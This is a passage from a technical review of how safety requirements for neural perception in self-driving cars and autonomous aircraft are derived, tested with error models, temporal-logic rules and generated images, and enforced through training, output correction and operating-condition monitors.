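The safety proposition requires every output to be inside the contract, so strictly speaking it does not apply to the landing system. During the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of outputs were inside the contract and about 14 per landing were outside it. A single deviation evidently does little harm when the next image corrects it. But 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The measured share is valid only if the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as in the samples.

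A contract can also work in the opposite direction. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network that takes a perception output and returns a region that very probably contains the true value. The regions missed the true value in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. A quadcopter used them to land safely on a pad, which it failed to do without them. However, the quadcopter needed a laboratory motion-capture system to determine its own position, and a car on a public road has no comparable system.

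### Injecting perception errors in simulation

When the controller is too complicated for such calculations, engineers can feed it wrong object lists and see what happens. They need a perception error model for this, a stand-in that receives the true scene and adds realistic errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write it as

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

where W is the list of objects that are really there and E is the error. The simulator already has W, so it does not have to draw any images.

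The researchers built their error models by running Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its object lists with the annotations. They sorted the results by the object's distance, its direction and how much of it was visible. For each combination, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected in the next frame, how likely a missed one is to stay missed, and how far off the reported position is. In the simulation, the error model removes some objects from the true list, shifts others and passes the result to Apollo's planning software.

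The researchers ran three scenarios 500 times each with three sets of sensors and counted how often the car came within 1 m of a pedestrian or another car, which they regarded as equivalent to a collision:

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

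In the pedestrian scenario, the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did. The car still failed to avoid the pedestrian because the reported positions were so far off that the planner did not identify the danger. Checking recall against a target could not have exposed this error, especially as the researchers counted any report within 10 m of an object as a detection. The scenario that combined the pedestrian with another vehicle was safer than the one with the pedestrian alone, because the car drove more slowly behind the other vehicle.

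For every run, Piazzoni and colleagues also recorded the longest gap in which perception did not report the obstacle. Engineers can use such data to set limits. For example, if the car kept its distance in all runs with gaps of up to 0.8 seconds and hit the pedestrian in many runs with longer gaps, 0.8 seconds would be a candidate limit. It would apply only to that planner, scenario and speed, so engineers would have to repeat the runs over the full ranges of a logical scenario and take the strictest result.

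The error models never add objects that aren't there, so they cannot be used to set limits on false alarms. They are also too coarse to represent short gaps well, because the nuScenes annotations are half a second apart. This matters in the braking example, where perception has only 0.6 seconds. An error model is valid only if the car behaves the same with it as with real perception. For models built from real recordings, the researchers consider physical tests necessary to confirm this.

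In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these weaknesses. They trained a neural network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors, including objects reported twice and errors that affect neighbouring objects together. They then searched for plausible errors that lead a planner into a collision, and increased the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Some of the errors they found were small. Engineers can either forbid each such error in the requirement on perception or build a planner that copes with it. The search shows that dangerous errors exist but does not measure how common they are, and a search that finds none does not prove that the planner is safe.

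### From missed detections to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Test results on single images do not fit into it directly, because the main claim is about collisions. Engineers can connect the two by defining a pattern of perception errors that is dangerous for the vehicle:

1. The main claim is that the car does not hit pedestrians within its ODD, except at a tolerable rate.
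2. The dangerous pattern is that the same pedestrian is missing from k consecutive object lists.
3. Analysis of the controller, or simulation with an error model, shows that the car stops in time whenever this pattern does not occur.
4. Tests on recorded sequences show that the pattern occurs rarely enough.

The third step has the same role as the first condition of the assume-guarantee rule, and the fourth uses a measured rate instead of a proof about the network. The controller also determines what counts as "missing" a pedestrian. If the model places a pedestrian who is in the road on the pavement, and the controller therefore does not brake, the error is as bad as not detecting the pedestrian at all.

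In the braking example, perception has time for six images, so k is 6. If a model misses 5% of pedestrians in each image and its errors are independent, six misses in a row are extremely rare. But in the error models of Piazzoni and colleagues, a miss changes the probability of the next one. If the model has an 80% chance of missing a pedestrian it has just missed, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.8⁵, or one in 61. Both models have a recall of 95% per image, but a requirement on consecutive misses distinguishes them. To check that requirement, testers need continuous recordings of many separate encounters.

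Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a safety case for an example driving function and gathered the evidence separately for different operating conditions. They group recordings made in similar conditions, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime, and calculate the share of wrong perception outputs in each group with a margin for sampling error. A program can later use the same groups to warn that the car has entered conditions in which perception is unreliable. They accept a set of conditions if the probability of a *hazard* stays below a fixed limit. The share of wrong outputs does not determine this probability by itself, so they also have to link the evidence about perception to the vehicle's safety.

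### What the derivation requires of the system

The calculations above are about models of vehicles, and they apply to real vehicles only if certain assumptions hold. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines how well researchers state such assumptions. It reviews 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems in which software controls physical processes, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often depended on the system's starting state. Papers frequently left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and they rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. The reviewers chose the papers for variety and left out near-duplicates, so the sample is not representative of the field. But the findings fit the cases here. The taxiing aircraft has to start in the middle of the taxiway and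 pointing straight, and the landing contract depends on future lighting being similar to the lighting in the samples.

The derivation also requires a controller that engineers can analyse. The taxiing controller consists of a few if-then rules, and the lane-keeping controller is a short formula. The planner in *EMPERROR* is a neural network, so engineers cannot calculate its weakest precondition the way they could for a few rules or a short formula, and *EMPERROR* searches for dangerous errors by trial instead. A network that turns images directly into steering commands has no object list to which a requirement could apply.

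To check whether a perception output is permitted, engineers must also know the true situation, which simulators or reference sensors can supply during tests. A car in normal traffic cannot make this check, because it uses perception to find out what the situation is.

Other road users make the calculation harder still. The taxiway, the runway and the simulated lane had no other traffic. In a town, whether a late detection leads to a collision depends on whether the pedestrian keeps walking and whether the car behind brakes too. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a car that follows another while its own perception suffers from random failures, noise and a limited bias. The paper derives conditions under which the average squared tracking error stays within bounds, but deliberately simplifies the behaviour of the surroundings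 to do so. A bounded average also does not rule out a single large error that ends in a collision.

The size of the interface is perhaps the hardest limit. TaxiNet has two outputs, and the largest version of the model distinguished 303 combinations of them. If each entry in an object list has one of four classes and lies in one of 4,000 one-metre squares, it has 16,000 possible values. There are then more than 10³⁵ different lists of ten objects, even without their speeds. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose grouping outputs that have the same effect on the controller, which would reduce the nine outputs in their smallest model to three groups, one for each command. For a simple emergency braking function, nearly all object lists would fall into two groups, braking and not braking. A self-driving car in a town also has to give way, change lanes and adjust its speed to several road users at once,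 which leaves far fewer lists interchangeable. Requirements on perception are therefore much easier to derive for emergency braking than for urban driving as a whole.

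## Can written requirements be turned into tests of the network itself?

A recall target or a limit on consecutive misses applies to object lists, but testing a network also requires finding or making the images that the requirement covers. Researchers have connected text to tests of learned models by writing Given-When-Then statements about a model's scores on a data set, logical rules about the sequence of object lists, or requirements from which an image generator produces the test images.

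### Given-When-Then statements about scores

Gonçalves Motta (2025), in *BDD4ML*, a master's thesis from Rio de Janeiro, kept the Gherkin language and changed its subject from the behaviour of a program to the performance of a model. The framework supplies ready-made clauses for testing models that choose between categories and models that predict numbers. The clauses run in Behave, which does for the programming language Python what Cucumber does for JavaScript. For the pedestrian detector, an illustrative scenario of this kind could read:

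```gherkin
Scenario: Recall at dusk
  Given the trained pedestrian detector
  And the labelled test set "town at dusk"
  When the detector runs on every image in the set
  Then its recall is at least 95%
```

This text runs as written. The step definition for the second line only has to load a folder of images, because the people who sorted and labelled them have already decided what counts as dusk and as a pedestrian. But the *Then* line tests an average, so a failed run shows that recall is too low without identifying a particular behaviour to correct. The scenario therefore makes a performance target easier to read and to recheck after every retraining, without changing the target.

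Gonçalves Motta had graduate students apply the framework to a model from industry. The students wrote and ran scenarios with few mistakes. Of the participants, 84.62% considered the framework useful, 76.92% found it easy to use, and the same share intended to adopt it (percentages that would fit a group of 13). The practitioners who had built the model then said in a focus group that the framework could help with monitoring models and agreeing on requirements with colleagues. The framework has not yet been tried in a real development project. The results concern usability and opinion, so they do not show whether the scenarios reveal faults that an ordinary test script would miss.

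In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft, Rosenberg (2025) examined how well people understand such statements. The main example was COMPAS, a system that estimates how likely a US criminal defendant is to reoffend. After interviewing three experts, Rosenberg asked 20 people to rate the explainability of six Given-When-Then requirements from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 5.55 to 8.75. The lowest was for a requirement that a system with missing data should work as if nothing were missing. Another requirement was that at least 90% of high-risk predictions be correct. Participants liked that it gave a number, but wanted to split the requirement up because it also covered false alarms. Rosenberg concedes that a low rating could mean the participant either found the text unclear or disagreed with it.

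The participants also wrote their own fairness requirements. One participant limited the difference in false positive rates between racial groups to five percentage points, which is again a requirement on averages. Four others required the system to treat similar people alike, for example two people whose data differ only in ethnicity. A tester can check this on a single case by copying a defendant's record, changing one entry and comparing the two scores. This works because the record stores each attribute in a named column. An image has no column for the colour of a pedestrian's coat, so a tester who wants to change only the coat needs a program that can edit images convincingly.

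### Rules for a sequence of object lists

Some errors can be found from the detector's output alone, without labels. For example, if a pedestrian is detected in one frame, missing in the next and back in the one after, the detector has probably made an error. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language for writing rules that catch such errors. The paper gives the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of why sequences of frames matter. The sensors of an Uber test car had detected the pedestrian, but the perception software kept changing the object's class, so the car could not predict the person's path.

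STPL formulas combine expressions of time ("always", "in the next frame"), expressions of quantity ("for every object", "there is an object") and geometry, such as whether two bounding boxes overlap. In this notation, an illustrative rule against one-frame gaps is:

□ ∀a. ¬( ○ ∀b. (a ≠ b) ∧ ○○ ∃c. (a = c) )

The square means "always" and each circle means "one frame later". The formula forbids any object from appearing in one frame, disappearing in the next and reappearing in the one after that. Two entries count as the same object if a tracking program gives them the same identity number. A similar rule in the paper requires every newly detected object to also appear in the next two frames.

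Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their rules on six consecutive frames from KITTI, taken 0.04 seconds apart. The last three frames break the rule against gaps. The table gives the class of two objects and the horizontal extent of their boxes in pixels:

| Frame | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cyclist, 493–705 | Pedestrian, 541–649 |
| 4 | Pedestrian, 551–658 | Missing |
| 5 | Cyclist, 506–695 | Pedestrian, 552–669 |

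The positions of the boxes suggest that the pedestrian's box is present in all three frames, but with the wrong number in frame 4, and that the cyclist's box is missing from that frame. Because the rule tracks objects by number, it detects a real gap but attributes it to object 3 instead of the cyclist. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also describe a more complicated kind of formula that matches overlapping boxes of the same class instead of using identity numbers. Applied to these frames, it would attribute the gap to the cyclist.

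The rule also misses longer gaps. An object that is absent for two frames satisfies it, so a team that worries about six consecutive misses has to extend the formula to six. And a pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post may break the rule even though the detector has worked correctly. Another of the paper's rules allows for this by requiring that an object detected with high confidence disappear only at the edges of the image or behind another object. When Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran this rule on KITTI's own annotations, which testers use as ground truth, they found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings.

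A pedestrian who never appears in the object list breaks none of these rules, and neither does a phantom that stays in place for the whole recording. A rule about first appearances can partly address the problem of missed objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that a car approaching in the current frame was already present in the previous one. In a nuScenes recording, this rule flagged a car that was visible in the camera image but entered the lidar annotations one frame late. Similarly, a pedestrian who first appears in the list 15 m ahead on an open road was presumably there before. The warning comes too late to help the car, but testers can use it to search unlabelled recordings for late detections.

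*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) offers a search language for this kind of work. One of its queries finds traffic signs that a vehicle or pedestrian covers within 200 frames. *PerceMon* (2021) checked rules in a related logic while the perception system was running.

Two papers from May 2026 apply temporal logic directly to camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate from images how clearly each basic condition in a formula holds or fails. After one round of training and calibration, it can check any formula built from a fixed set of conditions, with a statistical guarantee that held on real driving data from Waymo. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines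 its conditions in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. In a simple simulated navigation task, its results closely matched those of rules that used the vehicle's true state. These monitors do not need an object list, but they rely on a second learned model to decide whether a condition such as "close to the car ahead" applies.

### Generating test images from a requirement

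*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a requirement in ordinary words and produces the situation to be tested, which a rule about object lists cannot do. Each requirement has the form "If [precondition], then the learned component shall [postcondition]". The main example, taken from Virginia's ban on following another vehicle too closely, is that if a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate.

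Mozumder and colleagues covered only part of the law. They chose a distance that they considered shorter than any the law permits, and they forbade only acceleration, although the law may require braking. Every violation of the requirement should therefore also violate the law, but this does not always hold at low speed. Ten metres is a two-second gap at 18 km/h, so a car moving off slowly in a queue may legally accelerate when the vehicle in front is 9 m away. The network receives a camera image, and the precondition does not mention speed, so it does not exclude this case.

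Preconditions consist of agreed phrases called glossary terms, such as "in the same lane". Engineers can join these terms with "and" or "or" and negate them with "no" or "not". "Within 10 metres" is shorthand for three narrower terms: within 4 m, 4 to 7 m, or 7 to 10 m.

**Labelling.** A program determines which glossary terms apply to each training image. For driving, Mozumder and colleagues used scene graphs, in which nodes stand for the car with the camera (the "own car"), other vehicles, lanes and traffic lights, and links stand for relations such as "is in" or "is left of". If a graph contains the links "own car is in lane 1", "lane 2 is left of lane 1" and "car 17 is in lane 2", the program follows them from the own car to car 17 and derives the phrase "in the lane to the left". For photographs of faces and animals, the researchers instead asked MiniCPM, a vision-language model, questions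 such as whether the animal has feathers, and told it to answer only yes or no.

The program selects the training images that satisfy the precondition and attaches the precondition's text to each. Mozumder and colleagues used these pairs to fine-tune Flux, a large text-to-image model. They trained only a small set of additional weights, which took about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one graphics processor. Without fine-tuning, Flux generated plausible streets, but some images had the camera at the wrong height or cars driving the wrong way.

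**Testing.** The fine-tuned generator receives the precondition as its prompt and produces new images. The network under test processes them, and a short program checks each output against the postcondition. The postcondition is thus the test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output passes. For driving, the checks are simple comparisons:

| If | then the network shall | Check |
|---|---|---|
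| A vehicle is within 10 m, in front, in the same lane | not accelerate | acceleration ≤ 0 |
| A red or yellow light controls the lane | decelerate | acceleration < 0 |
| A green light controls the lane and no vehicle is within 10 m in front | accelerate | acceleration > 0 |
| The car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer right | steering ≥ 0 |

Mozumder and colleagues trained the driving network on images from the CARLA driving simulator to output steering and acceleration directly, without producing a list of objects. If the network accelerates towards a vehicle, the test cannot show whether it failed to recognise the vehicle, misjudged the distance or responded wrongly despite perceiving the vehicle correctly. In a modular car, the first two would be perception faults and the third a planning fault.

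### What the generated tests found

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four data sets, covering handwritten digits, faces, simulated driving and, as a separate case study, animals. In the main experiment, with 19 requirements, 91.9% of the generated images matched their precondition. The average for driving was lower, at 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. The researchers checked the matches with classifiers trained to recognise the individual glossary terms. These classifiers rejected about 5% of real test images that should have matched, so some of the generated images counted as mismatches probably did match.

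With 1,000 tests per requirement, repeated ten times, the method found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. Some tests failed only because the image did not meet the precondition. To estimate how often this happened, several of the researchers examined 30 failed tests from each of the ten cases in which more than a tenth of the tests had failed. They put the rate of these false positives below 11.5% in every case.

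That rate is a share of all tests, not just the failed ones. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 m, the false positive rate was 11.3%, but probably almost every reported failure was false. All 30 failed images that the researchers examined had a vehicle within 10 m, so the network was right not to accelerate.

The generator had not learned what a distance of 10 m looks like. Some of its fine-tuning images showed a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead, which the precondition allows, and it evidently drew such vehicles too close. Mozumder and colleagues removed these images and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and its image did not match the precondition either. But removing the images also made the tests narrower than the written requirement, because the requirement still applies when a vehicle is 20 m ahead and the new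 generator learned from images without vehicles at that distance.

The red-light requirement failed for a different reason. The images were correct, but the network often did not decelerate. In the failed tests, the researchers saw red lights far down the road, where a driver would not yet brake. The requirement was too broad, and they suggest limiting it to lights within, for example, 25 m. The requirement for the rightmost lane is also too broad as written, because a car has to steer right to follow a right-hand bend, but the network almost never violated it.

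In the joint run at Kostal, a failure meant that two documents disagreed. With generated images, a failed test has more possible causes:

| Source of the error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Does not recognise glasses that are clearly visible | Retrain it |
| Requirement | Demands braking for a distant red light | Add a distance |
| Generator | Draws a vehicle too close | Change the fine-tuning images |
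| Labels | A face without glasses has the label "eyeglasses" | Correct the labels |

A person can usually find the cause of a failed test by looking at the image, which makes the method practical for finding faults. Passed tests are harder to interpret, because a test also passes if the image lacks the red light it should show and the network happens to brake. Even 1,000 valid passes in a row would only show, at 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than 0.3% of the images *this generator* produces.

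The generator also learns from the network's own training data. Mozumder and colleagues see it as a strength that the generated images resemble those data in appearance and variety, because a network can fail on unrealistic images for uninteresting reasons. However, if the training data contain no wheelchair users, the generator will probably produce few of them, leaving the same gap in the tests. In the driving experiment, images count as realistic if they resemble pictures from a simulator.

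### Changing one feature at a time

A follow-up, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, August 2026), partly addresses this. It starts with images on which the network meets a requirement and uses an image-editing model to change something that should make no difference, such as the colour of the car in front. A vision-language model then describes how the edited image differs from the original, and a clustering program groups the descriptions to show which changes most often lead to failures.

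The researchers tested the same driving network with 100 starting images per requirement and ten edits of each image for each feature. When they turned the vehicle in front green, 39.7% of tests violated the requirement not to accelerate. The rate was 11.3% for blue vehicles and 10.5% for trucks, so an average over all vehicles would have hidden the problem with green ones. The vision-language model also identified teal, which was not on the list of features to explore. Across the whole study, 16.3% of tests failed.

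SeFaR also covers an object detector, which is closer to the pedestrian detector in the braking example. The detector runs on an experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center and was trained partly on real photographs from the center's campus. One requirement is that if a pedestrian is in the rover's path, the detector shall label a pedestrian. The if-then-shall form works for perception outputs as well as for steering and acceleration.

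Some of the failure rates may overstate how badly the networks behaved. After changes to the whole background, the driving network passed only 9.7% of tests of the requirement not to steer left when it is already in the leftmost lane. If SeFaR uses the same kind of check as the earlier study, the limit is exactly zero, so even a tiny movement to the left counts as a failure. On a straight road, the correct steering value is close to zero, and a small change in the image may be enough to push the output past the limit. A tolerance based on how far the car would drift would separate harmless deviations from dangerous ones. For the green-light requirement, the researchers note that the light was not clearly visible in some starting images, and not accelerating in those cases is hardly a mistake.

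### How far can a vision-language model be trusted with the labels?

These methods get around the grounding problem by using another learned model to connect the words to the pixels. Errors by the labeller, the generator and the judge therefore all affect the test results.

The evidence on labelling is encouraging for simple features. Mozumder and colleagues built two sets of generators for faces, one with MiniCPM's labels and one with human labels, and the images matched their preconditions in 95.2% and 95.5% of cases respectively. The human labels also contained errors. Among ten photographs that people had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair but that the classifiers had rejected, the researchers found one without glasses and four without wavy hair.

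Glasses and feathers are easier to judge in an image than distances. The labels for the driving images came from scene graphs, so the experiment does not show whether a vision-language model can tell 9 m from 11 m. Mozumder and colleagues say that people find this difficult too.

*SeFaR* also used MiniCPM to check whether edited pictures of the Martian surface still showed big rocks, and MiniCPM accepted 99.7% of them. Purpose-built classifiers checked the other data sets, accepting 91.3% of the driving images and 95.5% of the rover images. The higher figure for Mars may mean that big rocks survive editing well, or that MiniCPM too often accepts images that no longer show them. Testers would need a sample of images with human labels, including some from which the rocks have disappeared, to find out. More recent vision-language models are probably more accurate, but a team would still have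 to measure their error rate on its own images and for its own terms. Checking with a different model from the one that labelled the training images reduces the risk that both make the same mistake.

For the pedestrian detector, a generated test might start from the requirement "If a pedestrian is in the car's lane, 30 m ahead, at dusk, then the model shall report a pedestrian." A vision-language model could check whether the image shows a pedestrian at dusk, and a program could look for "pedestrian" in the detector's object list. The reported position, which mattered a lot in the simulations of Piazzoni and colleagues, is harder to check. A generated image comes with a written description but no coordinates, so there is no true distance to compare with the detector's estimate.

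## Can the model be made to meet a requirement derived from the vehicle?

Setting a limit and testing the network against it do not change how the network behaves. If the pedestrian detector in the braking example too often misses someone six times in a row, engineers can retrain it on the errors that endanger the car, correct its output before planning uses it, or monitor it on the road and restrict the car when its output seems unreliable.

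### Training with rules for the vehicle

Ordinary training penalises an error by how far the output is from the label. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, made the penalty depend on what the error does to the vehicle. They wrote four rules, each of which gives every moment of a simulated drive a violation score, with 0 for full compliance:

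| Rule | Violation score |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Square of the car's speed at contact |
| Keep clear of obstacles | Metres missing from the distance needed to brake comfortably |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | Strength of braking while the road ahead is clear |
| Make progress | Shortfall from the acceleration that a clear road allows |

The last two rules guard against false alarms. The reward for each detected object is

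r = β·r_pc + (1 − β)·r_rb

where r_pc is the perception reward, r_rb comes from the rules, and β sets the balance between them. If a wrong detection triggers a violation, r_rb is the sum of the violation scores from that moment to the end of the drive. Despite its name, this reward does not encourage collisions. The training program replaces the wrong detection with the correct one from the simulator, and r_rb determines how strongly the network shifts towards the correct answer.

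Fan and colleagues started with Pix2Seq, a detector already trained on labelled photographs, and ran it in the CARLA simulator. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the detector processed a camera image, a conventional controller accelerated or braked, and the program scored the true positions of the car and the objects against the rules. The program updated the detector 20 times, once after every five drives of 100 steps, for a total of only 17 minutes of simulated driving. The method needs the scores but no derivative of the controller, so it works with ordinary control software.

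The researchers then compared three versions of the tuned detector on a different map. They had trained all three in clear weather only.

| | Perception reward only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violation score, clear | 105.6 | 76.5 | 102.3 |
| Total violation score, fog | 479.3 | 129.4 | 164.0 |
| Accuracy on objects the rules cover, clear | 54% | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear | 66% | 58% | 68% |
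| Accuracy on objects the rules cover, fog | 25% | 63% | 69% |
| Accuracy on other objects, fog | 5% | 40% | 60% |

The baseline in the first column had also been tuned. There are example pictures for the original detector but no scores, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown. Training with the rules alone lowered accuracy on other objects in clear weather by eight percentage points. Combining both rewards avoided this loss but hardly improved the violation score in clear weather. The totals add squared speeds to metres and accelerations and are reported without a measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little.

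The rules cover only objects in the car's own lane that move in the same direction, so a pedestrian on the pavement who is about to step out counts as an "other object". The proof that the controller obeys all four rules when perception is perfect has a similar gap, because it assumes that no object enters or leaves the lane between steps.

The best version still had a collision score of 25 in clear weather, so training reduced the violations without meeting the requirement. The measured result in fog is encouraging for a detector that had never trained in fog, but it is not a guarantee. In the thickest fog, the version trained on the rules alone recognised only 28% of the objects the rules cover. The rules are easy to read, but they describe how the car should drive, so nobody can use them to tell which pedestrians the network will miss.

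A less demanding approach needs no simulator during training. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the measure of overlap between the reported and true boxes so that the parts of an object closest to the car count most. Each point of the true box has the weight (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α. For another car whose centre is 10 m away and whose rear is 8 m away, α = 4 gives the rear a weight of 2.4 and the front, at 12 m, 0.5. The network thus learns to avoid placing objects too far away.

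Two camera-based detectors improved slightly on both ordinary and safety-oriented scores. Liao and colleagues also applied the measure to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path. SparseDrive's collision rate, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its general detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. These figures come from nuScenes recordings, in which other road users cannot react to the planned path.

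There is little evidence from real cars. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes track tests of a network that plans the car's movements from sensor data, in which a dummy emerges in front of the car. The original network passed safely in one of five runs. It passed in four of five after further training on recorded data, and in two of five after training in closed loop, where its actions changed what it saw next. Five runs each are too few to rule out chance. In simulation, the improvement came mainly from slowing down in advance, and the braking response to the pedestrian remained limited.

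Closed-loop training may also leave perception unchanged. *AXE* (2026) tuned only layers of the planner, and the system's safety filter can still fail to catch a missed object because it relies on the same perception.

### Correcting the output

Correction leaves the network as it is and changes what the controller receives. Because a perception contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road does not know, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use it in reverse, as Sun, Yang and Mitra did for their quadcopter. The reversed contract for an output y is the set of true states x that could have produced it:

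M⁻¹(y) = {x | y ∈ M(x)}

The correction then runs in five steps:

1. The perception software reports the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.
2. A second network returns a set of true states that are compatible with this report.
3. The program discards states from which even a controller with perfect perception could not be sure to keep the car safe.
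4. It picks the riskiest of the remaining states, meaning the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane.
5. The controller acts as if this state were the true one.

If the true distance has been between 24 and 33 m when the model reported 30 m, the controller receives 24 m instead of 30 m and brakes earlier.

For the second step, Miao and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Repeated queries give different results, which together form the set. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of driving in CARLA, in 20 kinds of weather.

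The test case was cruise control with lane keeping. Three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. With true values from the simulator, the car completed all 54 safely. With real perception it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and did no harm in the other nine. The success rate depended heavily on the steering controller:

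| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by driving very slowly.

Miao and colleagues proved that the corrected car stays safe if the set from the second step always contains the true state. On test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and in all 12 failures they found moments when it did not. All three controllers used the same perception and second network, so the controller evidently affects how often the set misses the true state or how much harm those misses do.

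The proof also requires that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking, because a car that brakes in time for a pedestrian 24 m away also stops for one at 30 m. It is doubtful for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane has to steer right, which is the wrong action if the car is really near the right edge. The researchers chose the weights in their risk formula by trial and error to satisfy this condition.

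The method suits errors in distance or position better than missed objects. If the detector sometimes overlooks a person 10 m ahead, then "person 10 m ahead" is one of the states compatible with an empty object list. Choosing the riskiest compatible state would then make the car brake on every empty road.

The proof may not hold on a road that differs from the data, and the correction itself changes how the car drives and so which situations it gets into. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that a change in control can invalidate some statistical guarantees about perception, and that error rates for the same true state can also change after deployment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) found no earlier work on perception contracts that gives a guarantee when the images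 come from a different distribution.

Peper and colleagues propose a guarantee that weakens gradually as a new environment changes the error rates, for example through fog. From data they estimate a range for each error probability, then use the worst case within these ranges to calculate a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a drive is safe. They then record drives in the new environment and calculate the probability 1 − γ that its error rates lie within the ranges. This gives confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. If fog changes the error rates, the confidence falls. So far they have tried this on a synthetic example and a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill. The method also needs recordings with known true positions from the new environment, so it cannot help a car that runs into unexpected fog.

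Unlike the rules in the training experiment, a reversed contract describes the model, because it specifies how far the true value may be from a given output. In the cruise control study, however, the contract is a neural network, so no one can read it as text.

### Monitoring the conditions

The groups of driving conditions in the safety case by Salvi and colleagues come from a monitor made of readable rules. The monitor predicts whether the detector is likely to make an error from eight inputs: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, whether the image is blurry, whether it is low in contrast, and scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. Unlike the taxiing monitor, which checks its network's estimates, it does not check the object list.

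The researchers ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on about 6,100 road images and recorded where it missed something. A learning program sorted the images by their conditions into ten groups, each with one typical example, and derived a rule from each group. The rules are fuzzy, which means that an image belongs to a group to a degree between 0 and 1, and the degree is lower the more the image differs from the typical example. Eight groups counted as reliable and two as unreliable. In words, one rule is: "If it is a clear night on a city street and the image has a brightness of about 18, a contrast of 2.2 and a clearness of 0.12, do not trust the detector."

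Salvi and colleagues turned these rules into an ODD specification in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs. The specification includes clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather, and excludes the two unreliable groups. But it gives only the typical values of each excluded group, so a reader cannot tell how dark an image may be before it is excluded. The accepted groups are also only relatively reliable, since their rate of missed objects was still 23%.

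To test the monitor, the researchers used new images from within this ODD. Some part of about 41% of these images escaped the detector. The monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of all images and was right in just over half of these cases, so it caught about one in 24 of the errors. In a second comparison, only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car counted as errors:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses not caught | False alarms |
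|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely disturbed the car, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain because the ODD already excludes the worst conditions. However, about 11 dangerous misses remained in some 2,300 images. The neural network caught most of those it faced, but it raised false alarms in three quarters of all images. With so few dangerous cases, the comparison cannot rank the monitors precisely.

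These rules describe the conditions under which engineers trust the detector, but they do not determine what it will report there. A pedestrian in unusual clothing on a bright day would not trigger an alarm. The rules are also based on past images, so the evaluation assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD.

### Detecting that the car has left its ODD

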